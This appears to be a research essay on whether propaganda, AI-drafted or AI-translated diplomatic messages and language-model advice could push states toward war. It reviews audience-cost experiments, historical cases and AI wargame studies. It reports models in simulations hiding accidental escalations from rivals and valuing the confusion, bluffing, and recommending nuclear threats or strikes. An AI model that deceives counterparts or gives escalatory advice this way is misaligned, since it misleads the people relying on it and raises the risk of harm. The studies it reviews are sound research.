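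Politicians expect voters to disapprove of leaders who make empty threats. In 2006 Tomz and three students gave 47 British members of parliament a story about a prime minister who either made an empty threat or stayed out. Of those who read about the empty threat, 59 percent thought most voters would disapprove, compared with 15 percent of those who read about the prime minister staying out. Because the sample is tiny, the true gap could be anywhere from 19 to 66 points. The politicians were less sure that democracies differ from dictatorships. In a larger group, 46 percent thought a democratic leader who backed down was more likely to lose power, but 32 percent thought a dictator was. Some pointed out that a dictator depends on looking strong and may die if he loses power.

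In 2023 researchers ran a version of the experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 people in each country. People in all seven countries approved less of the leader who made an empty threat, but the average drop in approval was about half the size of the drop in the original American experiment.

The penalty for backing down can make a threat believable only if the threatened side knows about it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, told 1,404 Americans that a foreign country was in dispute with the United States over a military base. Some participants read that the country's leader had threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. They expected his approval among his own people to be 28.6 points lower than participants who read about no threat did. The gap was about the same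 whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship.

These surveys probably exaggerate the pressure on a real leader. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that people dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so the answers may reveal little about foreign policy. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger showed in 2016 that some of the disapproval is for making the threat at all, which a leader cannot undo by carrying it out. Surveys also tell respondents directly about the broken promise, while a real government can talk about something else.

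### Looking for leaders who had no way out

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for leaders trapped by audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders rarely make threats specific enough to trap them. They warn of "grave consequences" without saying what these are. If they back down, they can argue, for example, that the other side did something slightly different from what the threat covered, or that a small measure, such as boycotting the Olympics, carried it out. Ronald Reagan's administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there after all.

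The best proof of audience costs would be a public that opposed force, heard its leader threaten to use it anyway, and then punished the leader for not following through. Snyder and Borghard could not find a clear example. Where voters punished weakness, they had wanted a hard line before the leader said anything. In 1956, Britain's government issued a clear ultimatum over the Suez Canal, used force, and then backed down. By Snyder and Borghard's account, the public did not punish it for backing down.

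Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, doubt that historical files can settle the debate, because a leader using the public to strengthen a threat would be unlikely to write that down. Slantchev, in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, offers the 1962 war between India and China as a counterexample. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had negotiated over the border in secret for years until the opposition forced him to publish the correspondence. The outcry was so strong that his government refused concessions and sent troops into disputed areas. China concluded that he could no longer compromise, and attacked. Snyder and Borghard count the same war against audience costs theory, since India's threats failed to make China back down.

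Which side is right about the theory matters little to whether messages alone could escalate a crisis. Slantchev points out that a leader would also find it hard to retreat if the public became more warlike during the crisis, whether or not anyone had made a threat. Indian voters' reading of the letters, which were genuine, was enough to make Nehru's position harder, even if they did not care about broken promises. If the critics are right that publics punish weakness rather than inconsistency, a campaign that hardens opinion could constrain even a leader who has promised nothing.

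An Israeli experiment shows more directly that opinion can move politicians. *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2019) describes how 87 current and former members of parliament considered whether to attack bases in Lebanon after armed men crossed the border through a tunnel. According to the study's *Supplementary Information*, half of the politicians read that more than 75 percent of voters wanted the attack, and the other half read that more than 75 percent opposed it. In both versions, citizens were demonstrating and writing to their representatives. The politicians were more willing to attack when they read that the public favoured it.

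### Threats on social media

Leaders now make many threats in social media posts, which take seconds to write. Erik Lin-Greenberg and Benjamin Harris expected people to take such threats less seriously. According to MIT's *In international relations, it's the message, not the medium* (2024), they showed 977 members of the American public a warning to Iran, either as a tweet by President Joe Biden or as a White House statement. On a five-point credibility scale, the statement scored 3.30 and the tweet 3.22. Foreign policy experts from the United States, India and Singapore gave the statement 3.10 and the tweet 3.11. Capital letters and extra exclamation marks made no difference, and about half of the public respondents thought a tweet was an official government statement.

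A hasty post can therefore commit a leader about as firmly as a document that several departments have checked. This may also help forgers, since a post is easier to imitate than a government document, but the participants judged how serious a threat was, not whether it was real.

The wording of a post matters more. In another experiment, 1,001 American adults read that a fictional President Smith had learned of a coming North Korean chemical attack. One group read a post that only announced the danger, a second read a post that promised an "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options open, and a third read an explicit threat to use nuclear weapons. In the scenario, North Korea then attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American soldiers, and the president struck back either with or without nuclear weapons.

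When the president used only conventional weapons, the explicit nuclear threat lowered his approval compared with making no threat, but the vague threat did not. After a vague threat, people disapproved more of a nuclear strike than of a conventional one, and neither threat increased support for using nuclear weapons. A president who words a threat carefully can thus keep the option not to use nuclear weapons, even after a terrible attack. Advisers, allies or a forger could still remove that option by making people believe the president had promised something definite.

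### Radio, hatred and killing

Surveys measure opinions of an imaginary leader, but economists have used radio to study how propaganda affects real behaviour. They can do this because hills and distance determine who can receive a station and have little to do with what listeners already believe.

In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, while the radio station RTLM encouraged the killing. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared prosecutions in villages with good and poor reception. He attributed roughly 10 percent of the violence, or about 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. Much of the effect on militia killings appeared in neighbouring villages, as men who had heard the broadcasts drew in others. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed convicted perpetrators. Most said they had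 been recruited face to face, and few named the radio as their reason. Both findings could be true if the broadcasts mainly influenced the recruiters.

Maja Adena and colleagues found in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015) that radio helped whoever controlled it. While democratic governments ran the political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with good reception. The effect reversed within weeks of Hitler becoming chancellor in January 1933. Radio shifted the vote by a few percentage points. Later, anti-Semitic broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews in towns with a long history of anti-Semitism and reduced them in towns where it had been rare.

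A third study is closer to relations between states. In *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2014), Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues studied Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian public radio more than a decade after the war between Croats and Serbs. Many Croats listened for the music and entertainment. Extreme nationalist parties won about three percentage points more of the vote in villages with reception, and insulting graffiti about Serbs were more common there. The broadcasts were meant for Serbs, so they were not designed to anger Croats.

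These effects are large enough to matter, but the violence and most of the hatred occurred within a single country. Rwandan villagers could kill their neighbours with machetes, but Croatian villagers would have needed their government to invade Serbia, and no new war followed. Rwanda's station also had the backing of extremists in the government and army who were organising the killing, whereas a foreign chatbot would have no such partners.

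### The newspapers of 1898

The Spanish-American War is the standard example of a war caused by newspapers. William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* and Joseph Pulitzer's *New York World* competed for readers with stories of Spanish cruelty in Cuba, some of them invented. After the *Maine* exploded, the *Journal* blamed Spain before anyone had properly examined the wreck, and its daily sales passed a million copies.

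The most famous evidence against Hearst is a telegram he supposedly sent to an artist in Havana in 1897, promising to "furnish the war" if the artist furnished the pictures. Hearst denied sending it, and nobody has found a copy. W. Joseph Campbell's *Yellow Journalism* (2001) traces the story to a single memoir, whose author was in Europe at the time.

The timing is also evidence against the view that newspapers caused the war. They had campaigned over Cuba since the rebellion began in 1895, and Congress had called for recognition of the rebels in 1896, but President Grover Cleveland left office in 1897 without giving way. His successor, William McKinley, held out for almost two months after the USS *Maine* exploded. During that time, a naval inquiry concluded that a mine had destroyed the ship, though a 1976 study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover attributed the explosion to an accident on board.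 Senator Redfield Proctor, back from Cuba, described starving civilians in a dry speech that impressed businessmen who had opposed the war. The inquiry's report and Proctor's respected eyewitness account could persuade people who did not believe the *Journal*.

Public pressure did weigh on McKinley. Republicans in Congress feared that the Democrats would campaign on Cuba in the November elections, and some were ready to vote for war without him. Ernest May's *Imperial Democracy* (1961) argues that he gave in to this pressure and led the country into a war he did not want. Campbell found almost nothing in the papers of McKinley's officials to suggest that the sensational newspapers shaped their decisions.

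May and Campbell can both be right, because Americans had reasons for anger that Hearst did not invent. American sailors had died, and Spanish policy had driven Cuban farmers into camps where tens of thousands died of hunger and disease. Sober newspapers reported both. The *Journal* probably made the demand for war louder and a compromise more embarrassing, but it had campaigned for more than two years without producing a war before the *Maine* exploded.

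### Accusations that backfire

Hearst was an American writing for Americans. A foreign government that tries to rouse another country's public starts with less trust and may push people toward the opposite view. Chaudoin and Lim (2025) surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey for *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*. Some read that the United States had accused Russia of war crimes in Ukraine, some read that the International Criminal Court had, and a control group read no accusation.

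The American accusation made people less likely to believe that Russia was guilty and less willing to support sanctions. It also reduced their trust in the United States, which would weaken its next accusation. The court's accusation tended to persuade people, but its average effects were often too small to distinguish from chance.

Chaudoin and Lim explain the result with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If someone puts the probability of guilt at π and has known the accuser to be right α times and wrong β times, an accusation should change that probability to πα / (πα + (1 − π)β). Suppose someone thinks Russia is 60 percent likely to be guilty. If they have known the accuser to be right three times and wrong seven, the accusation lowers the figure to 39 percent. If the accuser has been right eight times and wrong twice, it rises to 86 percent, and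 if the accuser has been right half the time, it stays at 60 percent.

Propaganda is more likely to backfire when people know which government is behind it. Earlier research that Chaudoin and Lim cite found that Chinese messages praising China persuaded Indians, while Chinese attacks on the United States backfired. A government that wants to inflame tensions between two other countries therefore has a strong reason to post under local names, and language models make it easier to write like a local. It could also attribute a true accusation to a distrusted government so that people reject it. The Americans who found a supposedly Chinese chatbot just as persuasive were not judging a foreign state.

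### How much anger a leader can withstand

Public support for an attack differed by more than 50 points between the two versions of the Israeli story. Known campaigns have shifted opinion far less, partly because they reach so few people. A one-point shift might still matter to a leader who needs a few seats in parliament or depends on one nationalist party, since the voters that party fears losing may be a small share of the public. To force a secure leader into a war he or she opposes, persuasion would probably have to shift opinion by tens of points, on top of a real grievance.

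Changing what a leader believes about public opinion may be easier than changing public opinion itself. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 letters on political issues to American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3. The legislators answered the GPT-3 letters almost as often as the students' letters. During a crisis, thousands of such letters and posts could make a moderate public look furious. Polls would correct that impression within days, but the leader might have to decide sooner.

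The anger also has to last, or at least look as if it will last, until someone can punish the leader. About ten weeks passed between the sinking of the *Maine* and the American declaration of war, and the elections that worried Republicans were seven months away. Since most of the effect of a single chatbot conversation fades within a month, a campaign would have to keep reaching the same people. A government that could fall in a vote the next day, like the French cabinet of July 1870, has less time to wait for the anger to fade.

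Leaders with more time have several ways to calm the public. In January 2020, after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani and huge crowds mourned him, Iran fired missiles at a base in Iraq that housed American troops. Iran had warned Iraq first, and nobody died, but Iranian state media reported that 80 Americans had been killed. Trump responded to the strike with sanctions. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, China kept nationalist protesters off the streets, which left its diplomats free to negotiate.

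Some leaders hold back despite public anger. In November 2008 gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai while Indian television showed the siege live for three days. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh ordered no strike on Pakistan, and his coalition won more seats at the general election six months later. His successor, Narendra Modi, who had promised to be tougher, used force after attacks in 2016, 2019 and 2025 that each killed far fewer people.

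## Diplomatic messages written or translated by language models

A leader who decides to hold back, as Singh did in 2008, still has to make that clear to the other government. Officials write the message, someone translates it, and an analyst on the other side summarizes it for a busy minister. Many foreign ministries now use language models for part of this work, so a message could mislead its reader even if nobody forged it or meant to provoke anyone.

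### What foreign ministries use them for

The US State Department is the best-documented user. Its AI chat tool, which helps with research and drafting, reached 62,000 employees in two years, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, a page from the Technology Modernization Fund, the government fund that put $18.2 million into the project. Much of the department's writing goes into cables, the formal reports that diplomats send home, and staff produced an average of 6,300 a day in 2023.

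The fund has an interest in showing good results, and its figures are hard to reconcile. If all 62,000 employees saved the reported average of two hours a week, the total would be 124,000 hours, but the fund attributes 20,000 to the tool's main uses. Many of the employees probably use it only occasionally.

Other ministries have built tools for narrower jobs. France's DiploIA has translated and transcribed for 13,000 diplomatic staff since May 2025, according to Slator's *French Government Quietly Deploys a Language AI Tool for 13K Diplomats*. The Foreign Service Journal's *Beyond Borders* (2026) describes AI tools for real-time translation at Estonia's foreign ministry. Slunkin (2025) reports in *AI-Powered Diplomacy* that a language model at Britain's Foreign Office drafts replies to routine emails about matters such as lost passports, and officers then approve or edit the drafts. He also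 quotes Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, who in 2023 had ChatGPT write his talking points for a meeting and found them close enough to his department's version "to be scary".

Mamakou, Markantoni and Kargas (2025), in *Leveraging AI in Diplomacy*, surveyed 39 people, mostly diplomats. About 40 percent used AI tools every day, 71 percent used language-processing tools (a group that includes translation software), and 55 percent used tools that generate text. Only four people used AI to forecast risks. The sample is tiny, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, but the results match the ministries' descriptions of diplomats using these systems mostly to work with text.

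No public evidence shows that any ministry has sent a rival state a crisis message that no official had read. The more immediate risk is that an official reads a fluent draft or translation too quickly to notice changes to the message.

### A changed shade of meaning

In a joint diplomatic statement, "took note of" is neutral, "welcomed" implies approval and "condemned" is the strongest rebuke, according to *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* from NYU's Center on International Cooperation. A writer could swap the first two for variety in other contexts, but between governments the swap would signal a change of policy.

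The most famous case of a misread word began on 26 July 1945, when the United States, Britain and China called on Japan to surrender or face "prompt and utter destruction". Japan's cabinet put off its answer, hoping that the Soviet Union would mediate. On 28 July the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, told reporters that his government would *mokusatsu* the declaration. The word, written with the characters for "silence" and "kill", can mean anything from withholding comment to treating something with silent contempt. The Japanese news agency Domei translated it into English as "ignore", and American newspapers reported a rejection. On 6 August an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

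The translation of one word explains less about the bombing than popular accounts often claim. By most accounts Suzuki also said that the declaration had no great value and that Japan would fight on, so his statement could hardly be read as neutral. The American order to drop the bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August is dated 25 July, the day before the declaration. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese foreign minister's telegrams to Moscow, so Washington already knew that Japan wanted Soviet mediation and would not accept unconditional surrender. Japan's leaders were still divided over terms on 9 August, after Hiroshima and the Soviet attack. President Truman could have withdrawn the order, and a clear request for more time might have given him a reason to, but Suzuki had not made one.

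In the second famous case, the interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev, translated the Russian word for word. On 18 November 1956, two weeks after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Western diplomats at a reception in Moscow that history was on his side, and added, "We will bury you." Khrushchev later explained that capitalism's own workers would bury it, echoing Marx, who had called the working class its gravedigger. Western envoys walked out, but no government is known to have changed its military plans. The phrase hardened American opinion of Khrushchev for years, though the crackdown in Hungary was a better reason to distrust him.

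In both cases the English wording came from the speaker's own side, through Domei and Sukhodrev. Governments usually bring their own interpreters to meetings because those interpreters know what their leader means. An official who pastes a foreign statement into a language model has no such interpreter, but can ask the model for other readings of a word like *mokusatsu* and get them within seconds, which American newspaper readers could not do in 1945.

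In October 2017, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian building worker's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him without having an Arabic-speaking officer read the post. They released him some hours later. In January 2020, while China's leader Xi Jinping was visiting Myanmar, the same company's software turned his name into an obscenity in English versions of Burmese posts. Facebook apologised for the error, which was embarrassing but did no harm. Nobody would have taken the obscenity for Myanmar's policy, but the police could believe that a suspect had written "attack them". Current models translate much better than the software of 2017, but their remaining errors are likely to be believable because the sentences around them read well.

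Summaries can also shift meaning. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read either original texts about artificial sweeteners or versions that AI systems had relayed about a hundred times. Readers rated the relayed versions as more credible, by 0.5 to 1 point on a seven-point scale, even when the original was full of caveats. The effect on what readers intended to do was weaker.

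Even a few rounds of translation and summary can remove an expression of doubt from a diplomatic cable. If, hypothetically, the word "probably" had a 10 percent chance of disappearing at each of five stages, such as a translation, an embassy summary and a morning briefing, the chance of losing it along the way would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If the word were lost, a minister who read only the last summary would not know that the original author had doubts. The simplest protection is to attach the original text and have a person who knows the language check the sentence on which a decision depends.

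### A tone nobody chose

Some ministries have found that AI-written texts follow a small number of templates, according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy. One diplomat who read an AI-written address to the UN Human Rights Council said that "no one would remember this address five minutes after it was given".

During a crisis, rival states compare each new statement with earlier ones and look for differences. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013) shows that Chinese governments have used a graded series of official warnings before going to war, including against India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979. Foreign analysts watch for the phrases used in these warnings. An official who asks a model for a firmer version of a protest note might get one of these phrases, because they appear in many firm notes, and send it without knowing its history. A model might also remove a stock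 warning that the other side expects to see, leading that side's analysts to conclude that the dispute is cooling.

There is no known case of either mistake in a crisis. The danger would be greatest while only some governments draft this way, since their rivals would still read every change of tone as deliberate. If everyone assumed that a language model had chosen the wording, an odd phrase would cause less alarm, but governments would also lose an easy way to send each other hints.

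### Careful wording as evidence

Officials also study how a text is written for clues about its author. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a long and emotional letter. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a stiffer one with a new demand. Khrushchev had dictated both, but some of Kennedy's advisers suspected that hardliners had overruled him. A language model can produce either style on request, so style would now be even weaker evidence of who is in charge in Moscow. This may matter little, since style was already misleading in 1962.

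The effort put into a message is another clue to its sincerity. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) applies signaling theory to everyday writing and argues that AI can make messages easier to write but less credible, because readers cannot reliably tell whether a machine helped. In three studies of workplace apologies, reported in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, Glikson and Asscher found that people considered apologies written with AI help less authentic and less sincere, and were less willing to forgive.

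An AI label on a message might make the sender look bad, or it might only make the message weaker evidence of what the sender is like. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this in two studies with 399 people. In the first, 119 participants imagined that a friend had sent them a message, either apologising or blaming them, after an event they had organised together went badly. For half the participants, the message ended with a note that AI had helped to write parts of it. ChatGPT had written all the messages, so the labelled and unlabelled versions differed only in the note.

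Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person was to write like that, and how likely a cold person was. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two. A message rated 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one scores 0.8, which is strong evidence that John is warm, while a message rated 5 for both scores 0.5, which is no evidence either way. The label made apologies weaker evidence that John was warm and accusations weaker evidence that he was cold. In the second study, labels lowered ratings of the sender's warmth after thanks and apologies but not after boasts and accusations.

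If the result holds in diplomacy, an apology known to be machine-written would soothe less, and an accusation would offend less. But the result comes from a story about a friend and a neighbourhood event, a setting far removed from diplomacy. Diplomats know that staff draft their opponents' notes, and they treat a note as the act of a government whoever chose the words. So the effect is probably small for formal protests and larger for a personal letter between two leaders, where the point is that one of them took the trouble to write.

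### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Governments read a rival's words mainly for clues to what it will do next. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London measured how closely language models' words matched their actions when they played national leaders. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash run two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

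On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, declared its own intention and then chose an action. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Each option had a hidden score between −95 and 1,000, and territory shifted towards the side whose action scored higher. The game ended if one side gained a big enough lead.

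Payne counted an action as matching the declared intention if the two lay within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Action matched the declaration | Action was more violent | Action was milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Payne puts the overall figure at about 70 percent, although the three rates average 66. When Claude's action scored below 200, a range that covers everything up to moving nuclear weapons forward, it did what it had declared 84 percent of the time. The rate was 27 percent between 200 and 500, and 40 percent above 500. In almost all the mismatches at these higher levels, Claude went further than it had announced. Its rivals did not adjust, although they could see the record of its earlier turns.

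The way Payne measured a match probably exaggerates that drop. The milder options are close together, so a model could announce a formal protest (3 points), carry out border incursions (50 points) and still be counted as matching its declaration. The nuclear options are at least 50 points apart, so only the exact option counted as a match there. Payne also seems to have grouped the turns by the action taken, which puts the turns where Claude went furthest beyond its declaration into the higher groups.

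#### Deadlines and concessions

Nine games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side that was ahead won. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its deadline games. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won six of its eight deadline games. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but lost four of its six deadline games.

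Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also had harsher stories. In one, the leaders were told that the rival might launch a nuclear strike within hours and that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". The games therefore cannot show how much of the change was due to the deadline itself. If much of it was, the most dangerous line in a diplomatic note may be the date by which the other side must answer, and a model that adds a date to make a draft sound firm would also make the note more dangerous.

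No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of all choices. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler explanation is that under the game's rules, a concession could only lose ground to a rival that did anything stronger, and nothing in the scoring rewarded peace. By contrast, a real government that pulls back its troops can get a ceasefire or a lifted sanction in return. The scenarios also repeatedly described backing down as a disaster.

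#### Threats and accidents

The models issued 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the rival stepped down on the next turn after 77 of them (27 percent). GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude 34, with nearly the same success rate, even though GPT-5.2 often failed to follow through. Payne concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, but the other 73 percent includes every case in which the rival carried on as before. He also doesn't report how often rivals stepped down without being threatened, so the threats may have made stepping down more likely, less likely or neither. Nuclear strikes rarely made a rival retreat. The paper gives the rate as 18 percent in one passage and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix table.

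Once a model took any nuclear step, even an announcement, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing its action with one up to three steps more violent. These accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. The instructions invited the models to consider telling the rival, but none ever did. The rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression, and some models treated this confusion as useful in their private notes.

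An explanation would have proved little, since a state that had escalated on purpose would also call the escalation an accident. Governments sometimes offer such explanations anyway. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan and admitted the mistake two days later, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that the simulated accidents could only make an action more violent. These accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament, both times after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war itself.

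#### What the rival could read

Besides picking options, each model wrote a short public statement and a conditional threat or promise every turn, in its own words. It is not clear from Payne's appendices whether the rival read that wording. According to the appendices, each side's signals became visible on the following turn, but the sample display shows only the names of the options, such as the rival announcing conventional pressure and then deploying nuclear weapons. The rival probably saw some of the wording, because in one game GPT-5.2 commented on Claude's repeated description of a territory as "absolutely vital".

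Either way, a declaration reached the rival only after the move it described. It could build or ruin a reputation but came too late to serve as a warning, which is the usual purpose of a diplomatic message in a crisis. Payne ran no games without declarations for comparison, so his results cannot show whether the declarations changed any outcome.

The games also don't test whether messages alone can escalate a crisis, because the models chose every military action as well as every message. Twenty-one games are too few to compare models across seven scenarios, and developers have since replaced all three models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that Payne ran every game in English, and it tests whether the cultural associations of other languages can make a model more restrained.

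### Experiments that change only the messages

Three later experiments compared games with and without messages. The one most like a war scare is in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026). Two copies of a model choose each round whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. Each copy gets its highest payoff by attacking while the other does nothing, and its lowest by doing nothing while the other attacks. Both get more if neither attacks than if both do. Without messages, 52 of 80 games (65 percent) ended in war. When each copy could post a non-binding public message every round, 34 of 80 (42.5 percent) did.

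The timing of the wars suggests that the content of the messages had little to do with the drop. All but one of the wars in each group began in the first round, and Chupilkin describes the messages as visible to the other side only in later rounds. First-round wars therefore fell from 51 to 33 before either side had read a message. At that point, the only difference between the groups was that models in one knew they had a channel and had a message to write. So few wars began later that reading the messages could have prevented almost none.

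The effect also varied by model. Claude Sonnet never attacked in either version, while GPT-5 Mini's war rate fell by 45 points, which accounts for half of the overall drop. GPT-5 sometimes proposed a rule that either side announce an attack one round ahead, but almost half of its messages argued openly for attacking.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small models played 19,200 ten-round matches of four simple games, some of them described as dealings between nations. In half the matches, the players exchanged a one-sentence message before each move. Players changed their move from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. They also cooperated more and scored higher when they exchanged messages.

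Steadier behaviour would help in a crisis because it is easier for a rival to predict. But much of the improvement came from two models that, without messages, had switched moves almost every round, even when one move was always better. Foreign ministries don't behave like that, so messages may have less of a steadying effect in a real dispute.

In the third experiment, reported in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargained over supply contracts. They reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time when they could write to each other and 96.4 percent of the time when they could exchange only numbers. Talks failed about three times as often without words, but failure was rare either way. Buyers and sellers of parts usually want a deal, and they can go elsewhere if they don't get one.

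In all three experiments, a model both read the messages and made the decision. A test closer to diplomacy would leave the decisions to experienced officials and vary only whether a person or a language model drafted, translated or summarised the notes they received, but no such test is known.

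## Language models as advisers to leaders

A persuasive message can also come from a government's own systems. For example, a staff officer might ask a language model how to deter an invasion and put the answer in a briefing for the defence minister. The advice can push a state towards war only if the model recommends something dangerous and officials act on it. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of recommendations from models, but they have run only a few experiments on how soldiers and officials use such advice.

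### Early wargames

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, with the same model playing all eight. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from disarming to launching a nuclear attack. They scored each action −2 if it reduced tension, 0 if it changed nothing, 4 for a show of strength, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack.

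The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with peace, a recent invasion or a recent cyberattack. Average escalation scores ended higher than they began in every group, though most of the increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02 after a peaceful start. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps. After a peaceful start, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and 7 percent of those of GPT-4-Base, which justified one attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." OpenAI had not trained GPT-4-Base to follow instructions or avoid harm. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack.

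The escalation score partly reflects how many actions a model takes. After a peaceful start, GPT-4 averaged 9.78, more than twice Llama-2-Chat's 4.44, although none of GPT-4's actions were violent and 2.6 percent of Llama-2-Chat's were. GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions as Llama-2-Chat. The study also had no human players, though Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious.

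In *Human vs. Machine*, published the same year, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared people with language models in a crisis game. They divided 107 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds into 21 teams, which advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon, then recommended a response after it misfired and killed Chinese crew members. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated teams playing the same game.

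GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. With so few human teams, some real differences probably went undetected. GPT-3.5 was more willing than the experts to let the weapon fire by itself, but both models also strongly favoured holding fire unless fired upon. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and their discussions showed what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". A leader who asked one of these models to stage a debate among advisers would have heard very little disagreement.

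### Hundreds of thousands of questions

Later studies asked models single questions instead of running long games, so that researchers could change one detail and see how the advice changed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published a set of 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that the scenarios yielded 66,000 pairs of questions and answers from seven models, and that Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, gave far more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* found that every model was more likely to advise the United States, Britain and France to escalate than Russia or China.

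In August 2026 CSIS researchers and the company Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger set of 151 scenarios on nuclear weapons. In 76 of them, models had to recommend how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate, choosing among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers put different real countries in the decision-maker's place and asked eight models every question five times, collecting 380,560 answers.

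The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 percent (Z.ai's GLM) of their escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers. No human experts answered the same questions, so the study cannot show whether these rates are unusually high.

Models often changed their advice when the researchers repeated a question. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent of them, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear advice, and for DeepSeek's model the figure was 42 percent. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks once has a 20 percent chance of getting that advice. An official who wants support for a threat can keep asking, and has a 67 percent chance of getting it at least once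 in five tries (1 − 0.8⁵).

A model can give more consistent advice than others without being safer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and recommended no escalation most often (58 percent of answers), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9 percent).

Averaged across models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of the advice to North Korea, 20 percent to Pakistan and 10 percent to the United States. In the earlier CSIS set, models seemed to do the reverse and give more escalatory advice to Western powers. Both results could be right, because the models and scenarios differed and a superpower with strong conventional forces has less need for nuclear threats. Jensen and colleagues also point out that some states, including Pakistan, do threaten early nuclear use.

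The difference could mislead an American analyst who asks a model what North Korea will do next. The benchmark tested advice rather than forecasts, but a model that so readily associates North Korea with nuclear threats might also predict them too often. An analyst who expects a nuclear threat may then recommend that the United States act first.

### Where the aggression comes from

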